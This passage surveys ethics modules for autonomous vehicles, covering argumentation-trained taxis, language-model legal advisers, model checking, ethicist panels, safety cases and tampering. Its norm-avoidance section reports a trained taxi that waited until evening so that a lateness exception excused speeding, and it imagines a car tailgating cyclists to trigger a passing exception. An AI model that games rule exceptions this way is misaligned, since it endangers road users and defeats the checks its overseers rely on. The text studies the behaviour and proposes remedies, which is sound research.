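Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines these ideas with the Jiminy advisor's method of settling disputes between stakeholders. In the resulting design, π-NoCCHIO, the stakeholders' norms help to train the learner. After each action:

1. The program turns the new state into simple facts, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "in a city".
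2. A model of each stakeholder, called an *avatar*, uses these facts to build arguments about whether each norm applies.
3. For each norm, a judge puts the avatars' arguments together. It accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects those they attack, and repeats this with what is left.
4. If the norm survives and the learner has not complied with it, the judge reports −1. Otherwise it reports 0.

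In the thesis's example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt, but law enforcement's avatar argues that the exemption doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. No other argument counters this one, so the norm applies and the judge reports a violation.

Once trained, the taxi chooses between actions by using both sets of estimates. Here a customer is waiting nearby and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

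| Action | Expected reward | Violation value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

Compliance takes priority over earnings, so only the two lawful speeds remain, and the taxi drives at 50 km/h because that speed earns more. The basic version counts every violation equally, so a parking offence counts as much as driving on the pavement. Alcaraz suggests adding weights or reporting each norm separately so that designers can rank the norms.

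Unresolved disputes are a bigger concern for a vehicle. If the arguments about a norm end in a tie, the judge applies a ranking of the stakeholders, and if that doesn't break the tie, the norm does not apply. If the norm protects people, a builder should make it apply when the tie remains.

The manufacturer can remove the avatars after training. This keeps the stakeholders' private information out of the car, and investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to see which norms applied. But without them the car drives using only learned estimates, which makes it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. It also can't follow a new norm without more training. An operator can switch on or off a norm the car has already learned, but so could an attacker, so Alcaraz suggests locking the most sensitive norms.

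### Results in the taxi simulations

Alcaraz tested the design on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi could move in four directions at two speeds. It earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost 1 point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one. Norms prohibited driving on the pavement, and also prohibited speeding and stopping on the road, with exceptions for those two. One passenger waited on the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi lost 5 points per pickup for the extra time. Each taxi trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

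| Environment | Difference | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Time costs points throughout | Scored 77 of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | Time costs nothing before the pickup, which earns a bonus | Scored the maximum, 140.5, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | As Taxi-B, but an override sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | Complied with the override |
| Taxi-D | A short stretch of pavement offers a shortcut | Depended on how strictly the taxi put compliance first |

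The maximum scores are the highest possible without a violation. In Taxi-A, a ban on using the taxi exemption lasted until the end of morning, but the taxi couldn't tell exactly when that would be. It lost two points because it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

The only comparison was between a strict version and a more tolerant one. The results therefore show that the taxi can learn these norms, but not whether it learns them better than it would with Neufeld's method or a simple penalty.

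### Tolerating small risks of a violation

The tolerant version uses *δ-lexicographic selection*. It keeps every action whose violation value is within a margin δ of the best, and then chooses the one with the highest reward. The thesis gives these values:

| Action | Violation value | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A strict learner chooses a. A learner with δ = 0.3 accepts violation values down to −0.3, so a and c both qualify and it chooses c. The margin also keeps tiny estimation errors from deciding the choice. In Taxi-D, with a margin of 1, the tolerant taxi cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict one, but committed one violation.

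Because the margin applies to each decision, the violations it allows add up over a trip. A car that accepts 0.2 expected violations at each of ten decisions accepts two in total. A builder could instead set one allowance for the whole trip and not apply it to norms that protect people.

Alcaraz also suggests making the margin a percentage of the difference between the best and worst values. At 10 per cent, the limit in this example is 0 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1, and only action a qualifies. (The thesis prints the limit as 0.1, which no action could reach.) But if the learner also has an option with a violation value of −10, the margin grows to 1, action b qualifies, and the learner chooses it for its reward of 20. The car would then break a norm because of an option it would never take, so a fixed margin is safer.

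### Norm avoidance

In Taxi-B, the taxi found an unexpected way to earn more. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness could excuse speeding. There was no penalty for waiting before the pickup, so the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast. It didn't break the norm against speeding, because by waiting it had made sure the norm didn't apply.

Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside. A tram that may speed only when it is behind schedule could stay at a stop longer than scheduled to collect more passengers. Worse, a car allowed to cross a solid line to pass a bicycle travelling below 20 km/h could learn that driving close behind cyclists makes some of them slow down.

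The proposed remedy holds the agent responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The agent avoids violations first, then avoids using exceptions it is responsible for, and only then considers reward. More elaborate versions also make the agent prefer a fully compliant route where one exists, and let it use an exception that it triggered while pursuing another legitimate goal. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one of six small test cases, while the three versions of the remedy did so in four, five and six.

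Alcaraz built the cases to cover the situations in the definition, so they test the logic more than how often the remedy would work on a road. The definition of responsibility is also broad. A taxi that slows down for a pedestrian counts as responsible for its own lateness, because slowing down makes lateness more likely.

Builders can prevent some norm avoidance by basing exceptions on facts the car cannot influence. For the bicycle rule, the car could use the cyclist's speed from before the car came within 30 metres.

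### Language models as advisers

A language model can work from a traffic law or moral principle written in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate it into logic first. Cai and colleagues use one to advise a planner. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) explains that their system searches a regional database of laws, manuals and past cases for those that fit the situation. The model then separates binding rules from safety advice and assesses each action the car could take. Near a school bus with flashing lights, for example, it would find the relevant law and advise the car to stop. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* notes that the system also gives its explanation in words.

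*Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) identifies delay and invented information as problems for this design. A slow answer could still help a vehicle decide whether to pass a cyclist, but it would be no use for emergency braking.

A model can also find the wrong law. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to identify which features of a traffic scene each of 310 provisions of Chinese law referred to. Without further training, it found 96 per cent of the right features, but only 19 per cent of the features it named were right. For example, it often named junctions or crosswalks for a provision that mentioned only traffic lights. After the researchers trained a short set of extra inputs for each feature, 76 per cent of the features it named were right, and it still found 95 per cent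 of the right ones.

The same model then turned the provisions into lists of things a car must and must not do. On a scale from 0 to 1 for word overlap with lists written by people, its lists averaged 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the best alternative methods reached 0.36 and 0.39. But word overlap is a crude measure of legal accuracy. "Reduce speed to 60 km/h" would score 0.8 against "reduce speed to 30 km/h" because they share four of their five words.

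The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every feature the provision mentions. If the car's perception misses the signs for a work zone, the planner receives neither the rules for work zones nor a warning that they are missing.

Jian and colleagues also used their method in a monitor that checked 20 self-driving systems on real roads with simulated traffic. Experts confirmed the violations it reported. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as pedestrians and emergency vehicles, and 85 per cent crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. The monitor checked only legality, so it could not determine whether a driver would have had a good reason to cross the markings.

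### Giving a language model moral principles

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the driving actions instead of only advising on them. They derived ten principles, including benevolence, moderation and trustworthiness, from 131 Confucian classics. A language model applied the principles to 135 motorway scenes, and a co-author with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy corrected its reasoning and choices. At each step, the system finds the three scenes in which the surrounding vehicles' positions and speeds are most like the present ones, and the driving model uses those scenes as examples.

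The researchers compared this guidance with several alternatives in a motorway simulator. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car made 30 decisions without a collision:

| Guidance | Lightest traffic | Medium traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with Confucian principles | 93 | 86 | 72 |
| The same scenes without principles | 85.5 | 77 | 67 |
| Scenes with general safety rules | 88 | 72 | 44 |
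| Scenes without principles, plus an instruction to drive cautiously | 93 | 76 | 55 |
| No scenes | 84 | 70 | 57 |

Adding the principles raised the success rate by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with the same scenes without them, but the car drove more slowly relative to the traffic. In the densest traffic, the car did worse with the safety rules than with no scenes at all. So sensible advice can make a language model drive worse, and a builder has to test the exact wording of the guidance.

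The experiment measured collisions and speed but did not assess whether the car treated anyone well. Even with the best guidance, more than a quarter of the runs in the densest traffic failed, which is too many to give such a model direct control of a real car. Bi and colleagues also tested the system on a motorway slip road using the same 135 scenes. Its success rate was 14 percentage points higher than that of an existing language-model system designed for several vehicles.

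Average success rates also don't show whether a model would give the same advice if it faced the same encounter again. A builder could present each encounter to the model 20 times, changing only details that should not matter, such as the order of the vehicles in the description. If the advice changes, the planner should not rely on it.

Agreement with people needs a separate test. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tests models on crash scenarios adapted from research on public attitudes, some with a family member or co-worker in the car. A model could match most people's answers there and still give poor advice about how long to follow a cyclist. The reviewed encounters that a builder collected before writing the module would be a better test.

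Some of this work can happen before the journey. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to maps of more than 1,500 km of road in nine areas where robotaxis operate. Experts can check such requirements in advance, and the car can look them up without waiting for a language model. The model would still be useful on the road for slower decisions in situations the requirements don't cover.

### From grid squares to streets

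*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed research on ethical learners published before 2024. Many experiments used simple grids, and only two used moderately sophisticated simulations, one of a smart grid and one of financial markets. Research teams rarely used the same tests and generally compared their designs with learners that had no ethics, an easy standard to beat.

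The taxi's state included its coordinates, so much of what it learned was about one small map. The taxi also received correct facts about its surroundings. If a perception error caused a car's judge to miss a violation, training could reward the car for that violation.

Rare violations are hard to learn from too. In two million training steps, a learner would meet a one-in-a-million danger about twice. Engineers can make dangerous encounters more common in simulation, but they must then correct the estimates for the added danger, or the car may become too timid for ordinary traffic. The simulated cyclists must also react to the car. If they never slow down when a car pressures them, training will not reveal that a car could exploit cyclists who do.

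The argumentation itself seems fast enough. Alcaraz took about six milliseconds to compute which arguments survive in a network of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks between them.

A builder could most easily adapt Neufeld's method, which trains the driver with norms and uses a filter to check the result. The filter doesn't depend on how the learned driver works internally. But like any governor, it needs a safe alternative when it blocks an action, so a network that produces a single trajectory would have to produce several different ones.

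## Testing and verifying the module

Neufeld's filter almost eliminated violations over 1,000 games of Pac-Man, but a regulator would need much stronger evidence before letting an ethics module influence a car. Reviewers have to check separately whether the module follows its stated principles, whether those principles are acceptable, and whether the vehicle behaves better with the module than without it. A module that forbids crossing a solid line may apply that rule perfectly and still leave the car stuck behind a cyclist for ten minutes. Another may have better principles but make the driving worse because its advice arrives too late.

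Dennis and Fisher observe that mistakes can enter both when people write the rules and when programmers turn them into code. Even a small module can go wrong in many places. In one fairly simple study with GenEth, the program that learns from ethicists' judgements, the resulting principle divided the possible choices into 13 regions, each with a different combination of ethical features.

### Checking every state of a model

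Model checking covers every situation that can arise in a simplified model, while ordinary testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try. An engineer supplies the program, a model of its surroundings and a property that should always hold, such as □(pass → clear), which requires the oncoming lane to be clear whenever the car is passing. The checker then explores every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the property, the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there.

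A module for passing cyclists might use four yes-or-no facts: whether the line is solid, whether the oncoming lane is clear, whether there is room for the required gap, and whether the car has waited long enough. A person could check all 16 combinations by hand, but with twenty facts there are more than a million. If the facts can change while the car is passing, verification also has to cover every order in which they can change.

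Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to ETHAN, the agent for uncrewed aircraft that ranks plans by the principles they break. In their scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming, so the agent requests alternatives from its planner. It can turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right, or return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft. It can also make an emergency landing, which breaks a minimum-height rule and risks hitting both an aircraft and objects on the ground.

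The model allowed the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any time, so it covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. For each of the four principles, Dennis and colleagues proved that if the agent chooses a plan that breaks the principle, every plan it has not yet tried would break that principle or one at least as serious. Each proof explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

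These properties name the principles instead of referring only to their rank numbers, so checking them can reveal whether someone entered the ranks backwards. An agent with reversed ranks would steer towards a crewed aircraft to avoid damaging itself. It would still pass a check that it follows its own ranking, but it would fail a check that it never risks hitting a crewed aircraft when another plan avoids the risk.

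The proofs assume that the planner has labelled each plan correctly. If a car's planner failed to label a pass as frightening to the cyclist, the module could choose that pass without violating any proved property.

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applies the same checking tools to a road vehicle. It proves that when the vehicle's agent can choose which obstacle to hit, it chooses the one that would cause less damage. The model represents the surroundings as a simple grid, so the result applies to the agent's plans and not to its performance in traffic.

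### What the consequence engine's proofs covered

The consequence engine, which simulates how each action would affect a robot and people nearby, was harder to check because its results depend on movement. Dennis and colleagues rewrote it for the same model checker and placed a robot and two "people" on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At every step, each "person" had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

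Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because people sometimes did, so they proved a weaker property: if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, the person never falls in. This held partly by luck. Whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole lay between the robot and the second person, so the robot never had to choose between two people it could reach. They note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares.

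The model also gave the first person no chance of falling in and the second a chance of about 72 per cent. In the laboratory, the original robot had saved nobody in 42 per cent of runs with two people in danger, which could never happen in the model. The model's grid was much cruder than the laboratory, since the robot could reach any square in a single step. A reviewer should therefore not treat probabilities from such a model as predictions about a real vehicle.

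Dennis and colleagues got a more general result by checking the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the person or the robot falling into the hole, and the person or the robot having a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 altogether. The engine never selected an action that would lead to the person falling into the hole unless all the other actions would too.

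This proof holds for any surroundings, as long as the engine predicts the outcomes correctly. But the engine considers only one action at a time, so it can choose a harmless action that leads to a position where every next action is harmful. Pulling out to pass a cyclist could be such an action for a car. A reviewer should ask for properties that cover the whole manoeuvre, including the return to the lane.

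### From two options to three

In both of these studies, researchers checked a program written to be checked. Bremner and colleagues came closer to checking the software that ran on their Nao robots, by writing a tool that automatically converts the module's Python code into a form the model checker can use. The properties they checked were versions of Asimov's three laws. Their version of the second law, for example, lets the module choose a task that takes the robot further from where a human told it to go only if the alternative would put a human in more danger.

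The model had 1,192 states when there were two tasks to choose from, and each proof took less than a minute. Adding a third task raised the number of states to 1,708,076, and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours. Bremner and colleagues could complete the three-task proofs only by assuming that the module's comparisons never form a cycle. Without that assumption, the checker was still running after a week, when they stopped it.

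They considered three tasks enough because the module generates three extra tasks when it detects danger. But it adds these to its existing tasks, and in the rescue experiments it compared five. A car's planner could offer many more. Engineers can keep the number down by having the module compare two options at a time and keep the better one for the next comparison, but they would then have to prove separately that the order of the comparisons doesn't affect the result.

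The assumptions behind a proof also need checking. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write down each assumption once and use it both to build the model and to produce a monitor that runs with the finished system. If a car's module had been proved correct only for messages less than half a second old, the monitor would detect an older message and could make the car switch to simpler behaviour. But the monitor cannot check everything, because a car has no external tracking system, as the robot experiments did, to show where everyone really is.

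The formulas can also be wrong. In Bremner and colleagues' paper, the printed formulas for the first and second laws use the task-comparison symbol in opposite senses, so at least one formula does not match its explanation in words. This is probably a misprint, but a model checker will prove any true formula it is given, including one nobody intended. A reviewer can guard against this by running the same check on a deliberately broken module, such as one that prefers the task more dangerous to people. If the broken module passes, the formula is not testing what it should.

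### Checking rules that are partly true

Model checking works best with facts that are either true or false, but a module may also use fuzzy rules, in which a risk can be partly high. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) propose a way to check such rules. Their case study is a care robot whose patient refuses to take medicine. The robot estimates the risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, then accepts the refusal or tries again, either later or at once.

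Dyoub and Lisi convert the rules into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which circles represent conditions and conclusions, and bars represent the rules that connect them. They follow the connections to look for missing links, contradictions, loops and duplicate rules. The care robot's 12 rules had none of these errors.

They then compared the rules with a reference model based on experts' views and found a serious omission. The rules did not account for the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. A search for contradictions could not have revealed this, because the rules were consistent without it. A car's rules could likewise be free of contradictions and still leave out the cyclist's discomfort.

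After adding the missing factor, Dyoub and Lisi compared two results with values from the experts. Each rule has a certainty factor, which reduces the strength of its conclusion. With a severe illness rated 0.9 and a bad mental condition rated 0.8, the strength of "high risk" was

min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

which passed, because the experts required more than 0.70. For a different patient, the strength of "try again later" was only 0.64, so that check failed.

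The failure shows why a reviewer should examine the pass mark as well as the result. The system reaches its conclusion through two rules, each with a certainty factor of 0.8. Dyoub and Lisi's calculation leaves out the second factor; including it would reduce the result to 0.51. With both factors included, even a patient whose every rating was 1 would reach only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. No patient could pass, so the fault lies in the certainty factors or the pass mark, not in how the rules treat this patient.

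### Comparing the module with ethicists

None of these proofs shows that the principles are good. To test that, Michael and Susan Anderson advocate an *ethical Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. As Dyoub and Lisi describe it, an ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

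A single percentage can hide important mistakes. Suppose the car should keep following the cyclist in 90 of 100 encounters and pass in the other 10. A module that always follows scores 90 per cent without doing any ethical reasoning. Another might also score 90 per cent but pass in front of an oncoming van in three of the 10 cases it gets wrong. A reviewer should report the results for each kind of encounter separately, and count dangerous choices separately from overcautious ones.

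The ethicists will not always agree with each other. In the dataset that Chang and colleagues used to test their rulebook, a typical person agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time. Requiring a module to match the majority in 95 per cent of such cases would set a higher standard than most people meet. A better test would be whether the module agrees with the panel as often as individual members do, and whether it makes any choices that the whole panel considers unacceptable.

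The panel should not include the people whose judgements the developers used to write or train the module. Otherwise, the test measures how well the module has learned their opinions. The panel should also see the module's reasons, because a car might stay behind a cyclist either to protect an oncoming motorcyclist or because it has misclassified the bicycle.

A module that makes no unacceptable choices in testing may still make some on the road. If it makes none in n randomly selected encounters, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 encounters, that limit is about 1 per cent, so a fleet that had 10,000 similar encounters a day could still make up to about 100 unacceptable choices.

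### Why dilemmas are weak evidence

The encounters in such a test should come mostly from ordinary driving. LaCroix reports that researchers most often evaluate ethical machines on moral dilemmas, and argues that this is a category mistake. In machine learning, a benchmark pairs a dataset with a way to score answers. This works for labeling photographs, because a picture of a cyclist has a correct label. A moral dilemma has no agreed right answer, which is why philosophers find it useful.

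Explaining people's intuitions about the trolley problem does not show that anyone should divert the trolley. LaCroix makes a related criticism of the later work on ETHAN, arguing that asking software to choose the least unethical plan assumes somebody has already determined which plans are less unethical.

Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts might reply that agreement with people is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this, as long as researchers do not present agreement as ethical quality. A manufacturer could make that mistake by advertising a car as ethical because it matched most people's answers to crash dilemmas, even if the car routinely frightened cyclists.

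Reviewers can still use dilemmas to find out what a module responds to. They can change one fact about an encounter at a time, such as the width of the road, the length of the wait or the distance to an oncoming van. If the module would have the car pass a cyclist when the van is 150 metres away but not when it is 300 metres away, something is wrong, whatever moral theory the reviewers prefer.

### Whether the whole vehicle behaves better

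A good module can still make a vehicle worse, for example if it repeatedly interrupts the planner. Reviewers can test for this in simulation by running the same scenarios with the module on and off. They should also test a car that has a simple fixed setting instead of the module, such as a time limit for following a cyclist, because a module that does no better is not worth the added complexity.

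This comparison needs to show who is harmed as well as the total harm. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing automated vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years, compared with a more cautious policy. Like Goodall, they note that such a total obscures who is killed. Suppose a module reduces expected injuries to passengers from 10 to 5 but increases those to cyclists from 2 to 4. The total falls from 12 to 9, even though expected injuries to cyclists double.

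As in training, the simulated road users must react to the car. Otherwise, a car that cuts in front of other drivers will cause simulated collisions that real drivers would avoid. Track tests with dummies and trained drivers can show whether the simulation accurately predicts stopping distances, passing gaps and delays.

### Scoring trajectories by people's reasons

Numbers of collisions reveal little about an encounter in which nobody is hurt. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, compare complete trajectories using much the same scores as their earlier supervisor for a car behind a cyclist. The method averages the policymaker's, the driver's and the cyclist's scores over each trajectory and combines them:

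S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

The weights w determine how much each person's reasons count, and B is a balance factor that falls when the weights are unequal.

In the simulated encounter, a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with 3.5-metre lanes and no oncoming traffic. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or keep following. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and following scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues state that the method does not endorse breaking the law, and present the result as evidence of a conflict between people's reasons.

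The scoring formulas can favour passing a cyclist more closely. If the cyclist's safety score starts to fall at 8 metres, as it does in the supervisor, increasing the gap from 1 metre to 2 raises the score only from 0.25 to 0.30. But if the car has to move another metre across the line to leave that gap, the policymaker's score can fall from 1 to 0.82. At equal weights, the method therefore favours the closer pass. A reviewer should reject any trajectory with too small a gap before calculating these scores.

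The balance factor, which is meant to stop designers from ignoring anybody, doesn't help because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number. It cannot change which trajectory wins, except that giving somebody a weight of zero reduces every score to zero and produces a tie. The paper's example value is also wrong, since the printed formula gives about 0.40, not 0.487, for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

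The method is still useful for comparing vehicles, because a regulator can apply it without seeing the manufacturer's code, even if the driving software is a single neural network. The regulator could also infer from a car's choices which weights would explain them. If the way a car passes cyclists makes sense only when the driver counts for far more than the cyclist, the manufacturer should have to justify that difference.

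Suryana and colleagues found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winning trajectory. They also acknowledge that the formulas may not match how people think about their reasons. A police officer, for instance, may regard any crossing of a solid line as illegal, whereas the formula treats it as slightly worse with every centimetre. Reviewers should check the scores against what cyclists and drivers report after watching or experiencing the encounters. They should not use the scores as the main test of a module designed to maximise them.

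### Arguing for the ethical choices openly

Someone has to combine the evidence from proofs, panels and simulations into an overall assessment. Safety engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument that supports each claim about a system with evidence. Menon and Alexander extend the method to ethics. They value formal proofs but point out that these cover only the specification, and that engineers have generally considered it infeasible to verify a whole vehicle.

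Their argument has five main claims:

- The developers followed a professional code of conduct. Audits and development records can support this.
- The vehicle's principles are clearly specified and fit the law and social norms. The evidence could include regulations and public consultations.
- The design preserves the intent of those principles. Engineers have to trace each one to specific requirements.
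- The vehicle meets the requirements, as shown by test results.
- The developers look for later conflicts, such as behaviour the vehicle has learned since its release, and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable.

British law requires developers to reduce a system's risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but designs that meet this standard can distribute the risk differently. More sensitive detection, for example, misses fewer pedestrians but makes the car brake for objects that aren't there, which can endanger people behind it. Menon and Alexander want developers to state which of these risks they put first and why. They describe ten *risk profiles* for this purpose.

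Two of the profiles define fairness differently. Suppose passengers face 6 units of risk and cyclists face 10, and the developers can remove 4 units in total. *Fairness in improvement* gives both groups the same reduction, leaving passengers with 4 units and cyclists with 8. *Fairness in outcome* reduces the highest risk first, so both end up with 6. Cyclists would want to know which profile a manufacturer had chosen, because it could honestly call either one fair.

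Another profile gives priority to a particular group. Menon and Alexander's example is a manufacturer that fears the bad publicity of injuring a child and programs its cars to protect children before adults in unavoidable crashes. German and EU rules prohibit this, so the manufacturer could not support the claim that its principles comply with the law. It could still improve how well its cars detect children in ordinary driving.

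The method lets developers declare selfish motives as well as noble ones, which is sensible because a manufacturer that had to give a noble reason for everything would probably invent one. However, Menon and Alexander had not yet applied the method to a real vehicle. A manufacturer writing its own safety case also has an incentive to leave out unfavourable evidence, so an outside reviewer should be able to add objections, and the manufacturer should have to answer them.

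### Faults and tampering

All this evidence applies to the module as the reviewers examined it, and a fault or a deliberate change can make it behave differently. Vanderelst and Winfield, who built ethical robots themselves, found that such a robot can easily be made to act unethically. A module that can predict which action would protect a person can also predict which would harm that person, and its settings determine which action it ranks higher.

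The change could be small. A manufacturer under pressure to shorten journeys could use a software update to give less weight to cyclists' comfort, and an owner might pay a garage to do the same. Each journey would look normal, and the effect might show up only in statistics from many cars.

This is a reason to keep the most important limits outside the module. If a separate governor enforces a minimum gap and a clear oncoming lane, a corrupted module can make the car too quick to pass but cannot easily make it pass dangerously. The car should also accept new settings only from an approved source and check them each time it starts. A regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprints of the files in cars on the road. This would reveal changes by the manufacturer as well as by outsiders.

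Protection can't rule out every attack or mistake, so investigators need a reliable record. Winfield and Jirotka proposed an *ethical black box*, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. Bremner and colleagues built a version for their robots. It records the time, everyone's position, the options and their scores, the module's beliefs, the rules it applied and the task it selected. They argue that sensor data alone are not enough, because an investigator also needs to see how the module used the data to reach its decision.

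Bremner and colleagues add that car companies have tended to let only their own experts see recorded data, and that the record has real value only if outsiders can see it. It should therefore be in a format that an independent investigator can read. The car also needs to store it where neither the module nor the manufacturer can change it, and to keep some of the original sensor data. If the module wrongly classifies the oncoming lane as clear, it will record the clear lane as a good reason for passing, but camera images from the same moment may show a van there. Since the images may also show pedestrians and number plates, the car should delete them after a set period unless there has been an incident.

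### A test plan for reviewers

A reviewer could apply the following plan to a module for ordinary driving. The numbers are starting points that a regulator could change.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Runs a model checker with as many options as the planner can send | It finds no counterexample for the real module, and finds one for each deliberately broken version |
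| Assumptions | Lists everything the proofs assume about perception and timing | Each assumption has test results to support it or a monitor that triggers a safe fallback |
| Principles | Asks an independent panel to judge 300 everyday encounters that the developers have not seen | The panel unanimously rejects none of the module's choices, and the module agrees with the majority as often as a typical member does |
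| Driving | Simulates the car with the module, without it and with the best fixed setting, then repeats a sample on a track | The module beats both alternatives on measures chosen in advance, and no group's risk exceeds an agreed limit |
| Faults | Delays, removes and corrupts the module's messages, including halfway through a pass | The car keeps the minimum gap and completes or abandons the pass safely every time |
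| Tampering | Tries to install unauthorised settings on a test vehicle | The car rejects all of them, and the separate limits still work if the module is replaced |
| Records | Gives an outside investigator the logs of 20 decisions | The investigator can reproduce every decision and its reasons without the manufacturer's help |
| Safety case | Compares the manufacturer's claims with the results above | Every claim has evidence, and the case identifies anyone who bears more risk because of the module |

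A module that fails the logic step needs correcting before anyone spends money on a panel or a test track. If it fails the principles step, the developers need to change the rules and repeat the proofs, because a new exception can conflict with an old one. The next panel should use new encounters, because the developers have already seen the old ones.

Updates to other software can also invalidate the results. If a new perception system reports bicycles ten metres later than the old one, the module's logic is unchanged and its proofs still hold for the facts it receives, but the car may begin passes it cannot safely complete. The manufacturer would have to repeat the driving and fault tests and recheck the assumptions.
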